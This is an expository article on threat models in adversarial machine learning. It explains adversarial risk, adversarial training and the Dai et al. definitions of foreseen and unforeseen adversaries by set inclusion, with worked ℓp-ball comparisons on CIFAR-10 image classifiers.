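# How foreseen and unforeseen adversaries are defined in adversarial learning

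## Adversarial examples, threat models and adversarial risk

Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose inputs an attacker may deliberately alter. Most of the literature concerns image classifiers. In the best-studied defence, the designer specifies which alterations an attacker may make, then trains the model to withstand them. Real attackers may make other alterations. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) formally defines two cases. An adversary is foreseen if every alteration it can make is in the set used for training, and unforeseen if it can make all of those alterations and others as well. Both definitions compare sets of inputs, so this section first explains what such a set is and what it means for a model to do well on one.

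### One small image

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. If the input is a greyscale picture, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the output against the correct label y, with higher values for worse answers. The simplest is the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training needs a smoother loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The model's risk is its average loss over the whole population of inputs, and ordinary training is designed to make this small.

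A network with low risk can still misclassify an image after a change that people can hardly perceive. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error. An input with such a change is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. They moved each colour value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

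The mechanism is easiest to follow in a model with no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images of digits. The model multiplies each pixel by its own weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The sign of this score, w·x + b, determines the label, which is either y = 1 or y = −1.

Now suppose an adversary may shift every pixel by at most ε. The most damaging move is to shift each one by the full ε, in whichever direction pushes the score the wrong way. The score then moves by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst loss that the adversary can cause is

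log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

(The formula in the paper multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which gives the right sign only when y = 1.) With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. No pixel changes much, and people can still read the digits. The errors come from the combined effect of small changes to 784 pixels. With n pixels and an average weight of size m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε.

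### Threat models

The rule "no pixel may move by more than ε" picks out a set of images around x. Mathematicians call it the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Other ℓp balls measure the change δ = x′ − x differently, by the norm

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean length, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any coordinate.

The choice of norm determines which changes an adversary can make. Most results in this field use CIFAR-10, a data set of colour pictures 32 pixels square, each represented by 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust models and fixed the usual budgets for this data set at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can change every number at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 budget, it can change a single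 number by up to half the entire range if it changes nothing else, but only by about 2.3 steps each if it spreads the change evenly over all the numbers.

Dai and colleagues define a threat model as a function N that assigns to each input x the set N(x) of inputs that the adversary may replace it with. They write this as N: X → {0,1}^X, which means that for each x the function marks every possible input as in or out of the set. The only condition is that N(x) contains x, since an adversary can always leave the input unchanged. If N(x) contains only x, there is no adversary. An ℓ∞ ball is the case N(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε}, but the definition doesn't require a distance. N(x) could also contain every version of x with slightly shifted pixels, every recoloured version, or a finite list of crops.

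The adversary's input x′ keeps the label y of the original. This assumes, though the definition does not require it, that the set is small enough for the true label to stay the same throughout. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states this as a condition on ε, and the RobustBench budgets are meant to satisfy it. The condition fails at ε = 0.5 on the MNIST scale, where an adversary could turn every 3 and every 7 into the same uniform grey square, and no classifier could label both correctly.

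The term "threat model" has a broader meaning in computer security. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model typically includes assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Dai and colleagues' N specifies only one capability, the set of inputs the adversary can reach. It leaves out what the adversary knows about the model and how much computing power it has.

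### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

Given a threat model N, the expected adversarial risk of a model f is

L_N(f) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ],

where the expectation E runs over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution. To read it from the inside out: take one input, replace it by the member of N(x) on which the model does worst, record the loss there, and average over inputs. The worst case applies to each input separately. Across inputs L_N is still an average, so a model can have a low adversarial risk and be hopeless on a few rare pictures. Uesato and colleagues treat it as a proxy for a more demanding quantity, the worst loss anywhere in the distribution, which would take an exhaustive search of the input space and knowledge of exactly the mapping from inputs to labels that the learner is trying to find. And because x belongs to N(x), adversarial risk can never be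 lower than ordinary risk.

Nobody has the data distribution itself. With a sample of m pairs, the counterpart is the empirical adversarial risk,

L̂_N(f) = (1/m) × the sum over i of [ max over x′ in N(x_i) of ℓ(f(x′), y_i) ].

If a model labels nine of ten test pictures correctly, its ordinary accuracy on the sample is 90%. If it also labels every member of N(x) correctly for only six of those nine, its empirical adversarial risk under the zero–one loss is 0.4. The other three count as errors because the model mislabels at least one member of N(x) for each.

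Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under all allowed changes, which is 60% in the toy example. Nobody can measure this ideal quantity by checking every change, because the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a single CIFAR-10 picture contains up to 17^3072 pictures with whole-number brightness values, a number with about 3,780 digits. The "robust accuracy" that papers report is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly after the attacks they tried. This figure can only overestimate the true value, because attacks may miss some errors, but every error they find is real.

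Even these optimistic figures are well below 100%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. On average, they classify 87.49% of unaltered pictures correctly and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model achieves 93.6% and 75.28%, so it misclassifies about one picture in four under the threat model it was designed for.

### Adversarial training

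The standard way to lower adversarial risk is to train on it directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over models of a maximum over allowed inputs:

min over f of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ].

Here S is the threat model used in training. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the program searches S(x) for inputs with a high loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on those inputs.

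Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, a one-step search that computes how the loss responds to each pixel and shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, whenever a step leaves the allowed set, moves back to the nearest point inside it.

The search is necessary because random changes mostly cancel out in the score, and a model trained on thousands of typical members of S(x) may never have been trained on a bad one. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise from the same ℓ∞ box on MNIST. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, and adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. The last figure makes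 the defence look stronger than it is, because the network was tested against the same one-step method it had trained on.

For logistic regression, the one-step method finds the exact maximum, as in the digit example. Deep networks have no such shortcut, because the loss inside the ball has many separate peaks and a climb from one starting point reaches only one of them. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with single-layer networks, and that exact methods do not scale to large networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods solve the inner problem well enough, but granted that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,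 says that adversarial training approximates robust risk and does not solve the inner maximum exactly. Training therefore reduces the loss at the worst inputs the search found, which may be some way below L̂_S(f).

### The set and the search

A threat model specifies, for each input x, the set of inputs the adversary may use in its place. An attack algorithm searches that set for an input the model gets wrong. The literature uses "attack" for both, which causes much confusion, because a new algorithm can sharply lower a model's measured robust accuracy even though the threat model is unchanged.

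Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the threat model as the "feasible set of the attack". They ran four attack algorithms on the same models, including the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which they attacked within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. On this network, Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores, left a robust accuracy of 53.10%, while three algorithms that use gradients left between 44.28% and 44.75%. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeded gave 44.04%, compared with 47.04% in the original evaluation. The model and the threat model were the same throughout, so the true robust accuracy was also the same, and it is at most 44.04%. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an algorithm as the difference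 between the true adversarial risk and the risk that the algorithm measures.

Obscurity can make a defence look far more robust than it is. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a defence that combines a network's internal readings of a picture at several noisy resolutions. Croce and Hein's four-attack package put its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 61.8%, and PGD with 500 steps lowered that to 54.0%. Zhang and colleagues then prepared the adversarial pictures on a copy of the model without the component that had made its gradients useless, and got 32.6%. Averaging the gradients over the defence's randomness gave 27.5%, and a longer search with a different loss gave 11.3%. They used only 100 test pictures, but a fall of fifty points is too large for sampling error to explain. All the adversarial pictures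 lay in the same ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so the defence had been weak all along under the threat model it claimed to resist.

An earlier version of the same report contains the reverse error. Its code ran the attack in stages and measured the limit at each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so after k stages the total change could reach k × 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The altered pictures were outside N(x), so they could not refute a claim about 8/255, whatever they showed about a larger threat model. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final pictures to disk and evaluating them with a separate script. The script does not have to account for how the attack works, because whether a picture belongs to N(x) does not depend on how it was found.

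Mądry and colleagues also proposed robustness against "first-order" adversaries, meaning all those that rely on gradients, and compared the idea to cryptography, where security proofs routinely assume an attacker with limited computing power. This is a reasonable goal, but it defines the adversary partly by its search method. Dai and colleagues' definitions leave out the search method, so two adversaries that can reach the same inputs have the same threat model, even if one uses an algorithm that nobody had thought of when the model was trained.

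### Training with one threat model, facing another

The training threat model S, which Dai and colleagues call the source threat model, is the one that the learner has access to during training. The target threat model T is the one that the adversary uses at test time. For example, a learner might train on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and later meet an adversary who can make all of those changes and also recolour the picture.

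The learner can estimate L̂_S(f), within the limits of its search, and try to reduce it. But the model's users will face L_T(f), and the learner may know nothing about T. This raises the question of what a model's performance on S implies about its performance on T.

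## Comparing the training and target threat models by inclusion

If the target adversary can only use inputs in the training threat model S, then S covers everything it can do, and a low risk on S carries over to the target threat model T. If it can use inputs outside S, the risk on T may be high even when the risk on S is low. Dai and colleagues therefore compare S and T as sets before they compare any losses, and use only that comparison to call the adversary foreseen or unforeseen.

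### Subsets, almost everywhere

A threat model assigns a set to every input, so comparing two threat models means comparing two sets at each x. In their Definition 3.3, Dai and colleagues call S a subset of T, written S ⊆ T, if S(x) ⊆ T(x) almost everywhere. They call S a strict subset of T, written S ⊂ T, if S(x) ⊂ T(x) almost everywhere. In the strict case, T(x) contains all of S(x) and at least one other input, at almost every x. T is then a superset or a strict superset of S. (Some mathematicians write ⊂ for any subset, including an equal one. Here it always means a strict one.)

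In measure theory, a property holds "almost everywhere" if the inputs where it fails have a total probability of zero under the data distribution. Definition 3.3 allows these exceptions because adversarial risk is an average over the distribution, and they don't affect that average. Suppose that brightness varies continuously, and that an adversary has unlimited power over pictures whose top-left pixel is exactly 0.5 but stays within S on all others. The pictures with that exact value have probability zero, so T ⊆ S still holds. If brightness is stored as whole numbers instead, there are only finitely many possible pictures, and "almost everywhere" means "at every picture that can occur".

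T ⊆ S must hold for every input, however rare, so it fails if an adversary has unlimited power over one picture in a million. An experiment would probably miss this failure. A random sample of 10,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), would contain no such picture about 99% of the time. A sample of inputs therefore cannot establish inclusion, which has to be shown from the rules that define the two sets.

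### The two cases

An adversary is foreseen if the training threat model S contains the target threat model T (T ⊆ S), and unforeseen if T strictly contains S (T ⊃ S). In both cases, the learner has S and m labelled examples but not T, and the goal is a model f whose risk L_T(f) is below some small threshold.

An adversary with T = S is foreseen, because ⊆ allows equality. This classification is sensible, since T contains nothing outside S. It is also the most common case in published evaluations. Croce and colleagues list as a feature of RobustBench that its threat models correspond to those used to train the submitted models. When a model trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 appears on the leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, its score measures robustness to a foreseen adversary, however strong the attack algorithms are.

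Ordinary training has the smallest possible training threat model, S(x) = {x}. Every threat model must include the unaltered input, so S ⊆ T for every T. If the adversary can alter almost every input, even by just one brightness step in one pixel, the inclusion is strict and the adversary is unforeseen. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 came from an unforeseen adversary in this sense, because the networks they attacked had trained only on unaltered pictures.

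The labels therefore describe a pair of threat models. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unforeseen to an ordinary network and foreseen to one trained at 12/255. The words are slightly misleading, because they suggest that the question is what the designer had in mind. A designer may know perfectly well that attackers will recolour pictures, and leave recolouring out of the training because it costs too much. The adversary is still unforeseen under this definition. (Other authors use the word more loosely.)

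### Testing a pair

Naming the case takes up to three steps:

1. Write down S(x) and T(x) in full, with the kind of change, the budget, the units and any limits on valid inputs.
2. Check whether T(x) ⊆ S(x) at almost every x. If so, the adversary is foreseen.
3. If not, check whether S(x) ⊂ T(x) at almost every x. If so, the adversary is unforeseen.

A pair that fails both checks has no name in the paper.

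"Robust to ℓ∞ attacks" does not describe a threat model without a radius. The radius's value depends on the brightness scale, so 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the same as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Showing that T(x) lies inside S(x) requires an argument that covers every member of T(x), but one member of T(x) outside S(x) is enough to show that it does not. Inclusion fails for the threat models as a whole only if it fails on a set of inputs x with positive probability.

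Balls in the same norm are the easiest to compare. Let S be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and T the ℓ∞ ball of radius 12/255, a larger budget that Dai and colleagues use in their experiments. A change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 also moves none by more than 12/255, so S ⊆ T. Moving one pixel value by 12/255 gives an input in T(x) that is not in S(x), so the inclusion is strict for every image and the adversary is unforeseen. If the learner instead trains at 12/255 and the adversary is limited to 8/255, then T ⊆ S and the adversary is foreseen.

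The inclusion test gives a yes or a no and doesn't measure how much larger T is. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner that knows about ℓ2 changes with a radius up to 0.50 and an adversary that can go up to 0.51. The adversary is unforeseen under Definition 3.3, just as it would be with a radius of 5. The two radii allow different changes even in images stored with whole-number brightness values. A radius of 0.50 lets the adversary change a single value by at most 127 of the 255 steps, and a radius of 0.51 allows 130. *MultiRobustBench* includes a separate score for how steeply accuracy falls between attacks of similar strength.

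Sometimes a larger budget makes no difference. An ℓ∞ radius of 8.5/255 is larger than 8/255, but if the original and altered images both have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, each value can change by at most 8 under either radius. The two sets are then identical, and the adversary is foreseen. This is why the limits on valid inputs belong in the first step.

A learner can always make a particular adversary foreseen by enlarging S, but doing so can reduce accuracy. In the experiments of *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), robustness learned at one budget generalised poorly to others, and training at larger budgets reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures and on pictures with small changes. The size of S is also limited, because beyond a certain budget S(x) contains pictures whose true label differs from that of x.

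### Two norms on CIFAR-10

Inclusion is less obvious when S and T use different norms. For example, S could be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and T the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, the two standard budgets for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates.

To find a member of S(x) outside T(x), change every coordinate by the full 8/255. The result is a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube in 3,072 dimensions. The Euclidean length of this change is

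(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.43 ≈ 1.74,

about three and a half times what T allows. To find a member of T(x) outside S(x), change one coordinate by 0.5 and leave the rest alone. This change has a Euclidean length of exactly 0.5, but it moves one number about 16 times as far as S allows. So neither set contains the other, and the two threat models are incomparable.

How much would the ℓ2 radius have to change before one ball contained the other? For any change δ with d coordinates,

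‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖_∞.

The left-hand inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest coordinate. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) uses this inequality with any ℓp norm in place of the Euclidean one. The right-hand inequality holds because each of the d squares in the sum is at most ‖δ‖_∞². Neither inequality can be tightened, because the left-hand one is an equality when δ changes a single coordinate, and the right-hand one is an equality when δ is a corner of the cube.

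An ℓ2 ball of radius r lies inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε if and only if r ≤ ε, and contains it if and only if r ≥ ε√d. For ε = 8/255, the largest inscribed ℓ2 ball has a radius of about 0.031 and the smallest containing one about 1.74. At any ℓ2 radius between these values, neither ball contains the other. This range includes both the usual radius of 0.5 and the radius of 1 that Dai and colleagues use as a target.

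By the same calculation, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.0090, or about 2.3/255. For a model trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 is therefore foreseen, while one with a budget of 3/255 is incomparable.

The range of ℓ2 radii for which neither ball contains the other widens with image size, because its upper end is √d times its lower end. For a 224×224 colour image, the ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 12.2 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Larger images therefore make it harder to treat one norm as a stronger version of another.

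These calculations treat the balls as complete, but a valid picture has brightness values between 0 and 1, and real attacks clip any value outside that range. Clipping removes part of each ball but keeps the inputs that the argument depends on. A coordinate at 0.5 or below can rise by 0.5, any other can fall by 0.5, and the adversary can choose the direction separately for each coordinate. Every original picture therefore still has a valid corner at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 and a valid picture that differs from the original by 0.5 in one coordinate. The inscribed and containing radii also stay the same, since the argument for each uses one of these two kinds of change. Clipping would matter for very large budgets, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 already includes every valid picture and a larger radius would add nothing.

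The table lists several pairs on CIFAR-10, with the radius after each norm.

| Training threat model S | Target threat model T | T ⊆ S? | S ⊆ T? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x} only | ℓ∞, 8/255 | no | yes | unforeseen |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | yes | yes | foreseen |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | yes | no | foreseen |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 12/255 | no | yes | unforeseen |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.03 | yes | no | foreseen |
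| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | no | no | incomparable |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.75 | no | yes | unforeseen |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | yes | no | foreseen |

Incomparable pairs are common because researchers choose budgets that produce them. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, study models that must resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates.) They point out that no ball contains another at the radii in use, since otherwise the problem would reduce to robustness in a single norm. An ℓ1 ball would need a radius of about 96.4 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, but the usual ℓ1 radius is 12.

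Training on several norms at once makes S a union of balls, and a target set can lie inside the union without lying inside any single ball. For example, let S be the union of the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the ℓ1 ball alone has a radius of 12/√3072 ≈ 0.2165, while the largest inside the union has a radius of about 0.218, according to a formula that Croce and Hein quote from their earlier work. An adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.218 is therefore foreseen, even though neither ball contains its whole set. The union adds very little here, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 is still far too large to fit inside it.

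Inclusion takes no account of the model, so it can miss robustness that some models have. A linear classifier that is robust on two sets is also robust on their convex hull, which includes every point on a line segment between members of the two. By Croce and Hein's formula, the hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.61, which is larger than the usual 0.5. So a linear classifier that resists the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also resists the ℓ2 ones, although the ℓ2 adversary fails the inclusion test. Croce and Hein conjecture that this holds approximately for neural networks.

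### Incomparable targets and the union with S

Incomparable pairs are a large gap in the two definitions, because they include many of the attacks that people most want to know about. Examples from Dai and colleagues include StAdv, which shifts pixels in space, and Recolor, which changes colours. If a model is trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and tested on StAdv, T ⊆ S fails because shifting a sharp edge sideways by a fraction of a pixel can change the brightness along the edge by much more than 8/255. S ⊆ T also fails, because shifting pixels cannot make any part of a picture brighter than its brightest pixel, while an ℓ∞ change can, unless the picture already contains pure white.

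Dai and colleagues deal with this by evaluating the model on a different target, the union threat model S ∪ U, where U is the new threat model. The union assigns to each x every input in S(x) or U(x). A test picture counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands both the attack it trained on and the new one. The union always contains S. If U(x) has a member outside S(x) at almost every x, the union is a strict superset of S, and its adversary is unforeseen. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 meets this condition on CIFAR-10, because every picture can be validly altered by moving one coordinate by 0.5.

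For any loss that is never negative, the risks satisfy

L_U(f) ≤ L_(S∪U)(f) ≤ L_S(f) + L_U(f).

For one labelled input, let a be the highest loss in S(x) and b the highest loss in U(x). The highest loss in the union is the larger of a and b, so it is at least b and, if neither is negative, at most a + b. Averaging over inputs gives L_U(f) ≤ L_(S∪U)(f) ≤ L_S(f) + L_U(f). Both inequalities hold for the zero–one loss and the cross-entropy, which are non-negative, and the left-hand one holds even for losses that can be negative. So if L_(S∪U)(f) is below 0.2, L_U(f) is too.

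By the same reasoning, the union risk is at least L_S(f). Suppose a model fails on 40% of pictures under S and 20% under U. Its failure rate under the union is then between 40%, if every picture that fails under U also fails under S, and 60%, if no picture fails under both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare the union risk with the average of the separate risks, which would be 30% here. They consider the union risk more natural for security because a real adversary can choose the worst change for each input.

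The 60% is reachable only if the model makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. The original picture belongs to both S(x) and U(x), so any picture the model misclassifies without an attack counts as a failure under both. For the zero–one loss, we can therefore subtract the ordinary risk from the upper limit.

Croce and Hein attacked a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, that had been trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. It correctly classified 83.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 48.1% under ℓ∞ attack and 59.8% under ℓ2 attack with a radius of 0.5. It therefore failed on 51.9% of pictures under S and 40.2% under U, so the incomparable adversary was the weaker of the two for this model. The failure rate under the union of S and U must be at least 51.9%, and from these figures it could be as high as 75.8%. The union rate would therefore considerably overstate what an adversary restricted to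 U could achieve.

Under ℓ1 attack with a radius of 12, the same network classified only 7.7% of pictures correctly. Its accuracy under the union of all three threat models was also 7.7%, so the other two threat models added no failures beyond those caused by the ℓ1 attack.

Whether the union is the right target depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads altered image files and learns to recolour them can still add small amounts of noise, so S ∪ U is more realistic than U. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign may be unable to adjust every pixel that the camera records. In that case, the union includes abilities the attacker does not have, and U alone is the right target. The inequality still gives a valid upper bound on L_U(f), but the bound may be loose.

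The union can also be too small, because it allows either kind of change to a picture but not both together. Tramèr and Boneh study an adversary that combines them, using a share β of the limit on one kind of change and 1 − β of the limit on the other. On CIFAR-10 with β = 1/2, it could move every coordinate by 4/255 and then one coordinate by a further 0.25. That coordinate has moved by about 0.27, far beyond the ℓ∞ limit, and the whole change has a Euclidean length of about 0.91, beyond the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so the altered picture is in neither ball. Since the adversary can also set β to 0 or 1, its threat model contains the union and more, and the adversary is unforeseen even to a learner that trained on S ∪ U.

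How much an adversary gains by combining changes depends on the kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for linear classifiers, mixing two ℓp changes does not raise the risk above that under their union. In a simplified statistical model of a classification task, they also prove that mixing ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts raises the risk, even for a linear classifier. A learner who expects combined attacks should explicitly include them in the threat model.

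Later work has dropped the superset condition. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) bound the difference between two adversarial losses and state that, unlike the 2022 bound, theirs assumes nothing about how the two sets relate.

### Targets that are larger on only some inputs

Another gap comes from the words "almost everywhere" in the definition of a strict subset. Suppose a model processes photographs taken from a car and was trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The attacker can make all of those changes and also put stickers on road signs. If 30% of the photographs show a sign, T(x) is larger than S(x) on 30% of inputs and equal to it on the other 70%.

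This adversary is not foreseen, because T ⊆ S fails with probability 0.3. It is also not unforeseen, because Definition 3.3 requires T(x) to be strictly larger than S(x) at almost every input, and here it is larger at only 30% of them. The two threat models are comparable, since T contains S. Replacing T with S ∪ T doesn't change this, because the union equals T.

This is probably an accident of wording. In set theory, a strict superset needs only one extra element. Dai and colleagues require an extra element at every x, which is a much stronger condition. A simple repair, which is not in their paper, is to call a target T that contains S unforeseen whenever T ⊆ S fails with positive probability. The attacker with the stickers then counts as unforeseen, as most readers would expect.

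The repair does not affect the paper's proofs. To prove their main bound on L_T(f) − L_S(f), Dai and colleagues use only one fact about the two sets, that S ⊆ T. In the appendix, they state a tighter version of the bound for any T with S ⊆ T, without requiring strict inclusion. Both results therefore hold when T is larger than S on 30% of inputs.

The 30% is worth reporting along with the name. On the other 70% of inputs, the two sets are the same, so the worst losses are the same. Under the zero–one loss, the stickers can therefore raise the risk by at most 0.3. If only one photograph in a thousand showed a sign, the adversary would still be unforeseen under the repaired definition, but the stickers could add at most 0.001 to the risk.

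The direction of inclusion can also vary from one input to another. Suppose S allows ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on every picture, while U allows 4/255 on dark pictures and 12/255 on bright ones. At each picture one set contains the other, but neither threat model contains the other as a whole, so the two are incomparable. Their union allows 8/255 on dark pictures and 12/255 on bright ones, so it is larger than S only on the bright ones. The original definition has no term for the adversary whose target is this union. Under the repaired definition, taking the union works for every U that is not foreseen. If U(x) has members outside S(x) with positive probability, then S ∪ U is larger than S with the same probability, and its adversary is unforeseen.

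## Other meanings of "unforeseen" and what each is for

Researchers had written about "unforeseen" attacks for three years before Dai and colleagues defined the term by inclusion in 2022. They did so because earlier papers had given it different meanings, and newer papers have added more. Depending on the paper, an attack may be unforeseen because the model did not train on it, the learner was not allowed to use it, or the defender had not yet heard of it. The same model and attack can get different labels under these definitions, so a claim of robustness to unforeseen attacks is hard to interpret unless the paper states which definition it uses.

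### Attacks left out of training

Dai and colleagues trace the phrase "unforeseen attack" to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Kang, Sun and colleagues studied a similar question in *Transfer of adversarial robustness between perturbation types*, where they ran 32 attacks of five types against adversarially trained models to see whether robustness to one type "transfers" to another. That word is more neutral than "unforeseen", which implies that the defender did not expect the attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* gives the example of an online advertiser who alters the pixels of an ad to get past a blocker trained on the previous generation of ads.

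In the 2020 revision of that paper, Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer" that leaves the true label unchanged, as judged by a human or another oracle. What a designer knows is hard to check, and it changes when the designer reads about an attack, such as the paper's fog attack. Kang and colleagues therefore add a practical rule that researchers should not adversarially train on the benchmark's six attacks (ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise). OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), describes the attacks both as "not seen during training" and as "unforeseen by designers of the model". Later experimental papers mostly adopted the "not seen during training" sense, because researchers can check it against training records.

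The best argument for this definition is that it doesn't require comparing sets, which can be difficult even for images. *MultiRobustBench*, for example, describes the search for a StAdv or Recolor change as penalising uneven changes without setting a hard limit on unevenness. This makes it unclear exactly which pictures belong to N(x), but we can still tell whether a model trained on StAdv. Leaving an attack out of training also serves the same purpose as leaving pictures out of the training data. If a designer has fitted the defence to an attack, a good score against that attack is weak evidence of how the defence will do against a new one.

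A 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, gives this sense a formula. A classifier's unforeseen robustness is

E[ min over x′ in N_A(x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ],

where the expectation runs over labelled inputs (x, y) and over adversaries A, each with its own threat model N_A. The indicator 1{f(x′) = y} is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 only if the model labels every member of N_A(x) correctly. The defender may not make use of any adversary in the test distribution. The formula has no condition on how N_A relates to the training threat model S.

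The formula takes the worst case over the changes available to each adversary, then averages over adversaries. Suppose a model faces eight equally likely adversaries, and is 80% accurate against seven of them and always fails against the eighth. Its unforeseen robustness is 70%, although an attacker who could choose among the eight would succeed every time. Under Dai and colleagues' 2022 definitions, the target threat model would be the union of the eight adversaries' sets of available changes, and the robust accuracy would be zero.

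A more basic problem is that an attack can be absent from training and still lie entirely inside S. For example, a model trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 has not trained on an attack that searches the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.03. That attack is unforeseen in the empirical sense, but every picture it can produce is already in S(x), so the model's success against it is no evidence of robustness beyond S.

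Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, come close to this situation. They trained on changes that are small according to a neural network's measure of visual similarity, and called five other kinds of change unforeseen because they had not trained on them. They also describe ℓp and spatial changes as "nearly contained" in the set of changes that people cannot perceive, which their training set was meant to approximate. Dai and colleagues object that the training attack was the strongest in the evaluation and contained a large portion of the others. Their objection to the word "unforeseen" is fair, but near containment does not make an adversary foreseen under Dai and colleagues' own definition, which requires T ⊆ S to hold almost everywhere.

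The empirical sense also depends on what counts as the same attack. Kang and colleagues ask for robustness to attacks "not exactly identical" to those used in training. On a strict reading, if a model is trained on attacks at 8/255, an attack at 12/255 is unforeseen, and so is even a weaker one at 4/255. A new search algorithm for the same ℓ∞ ball could also count as unforeseen, although the threat model is unchanged.

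### What the learner may use

Defining "unforeseen" as "not used in training" leaves a loophole. A designer could train twenty models without StAdv, test them all against it and publish the one that does best. StAdv would still count as unforeseen, even though the designer used it to choose the model.

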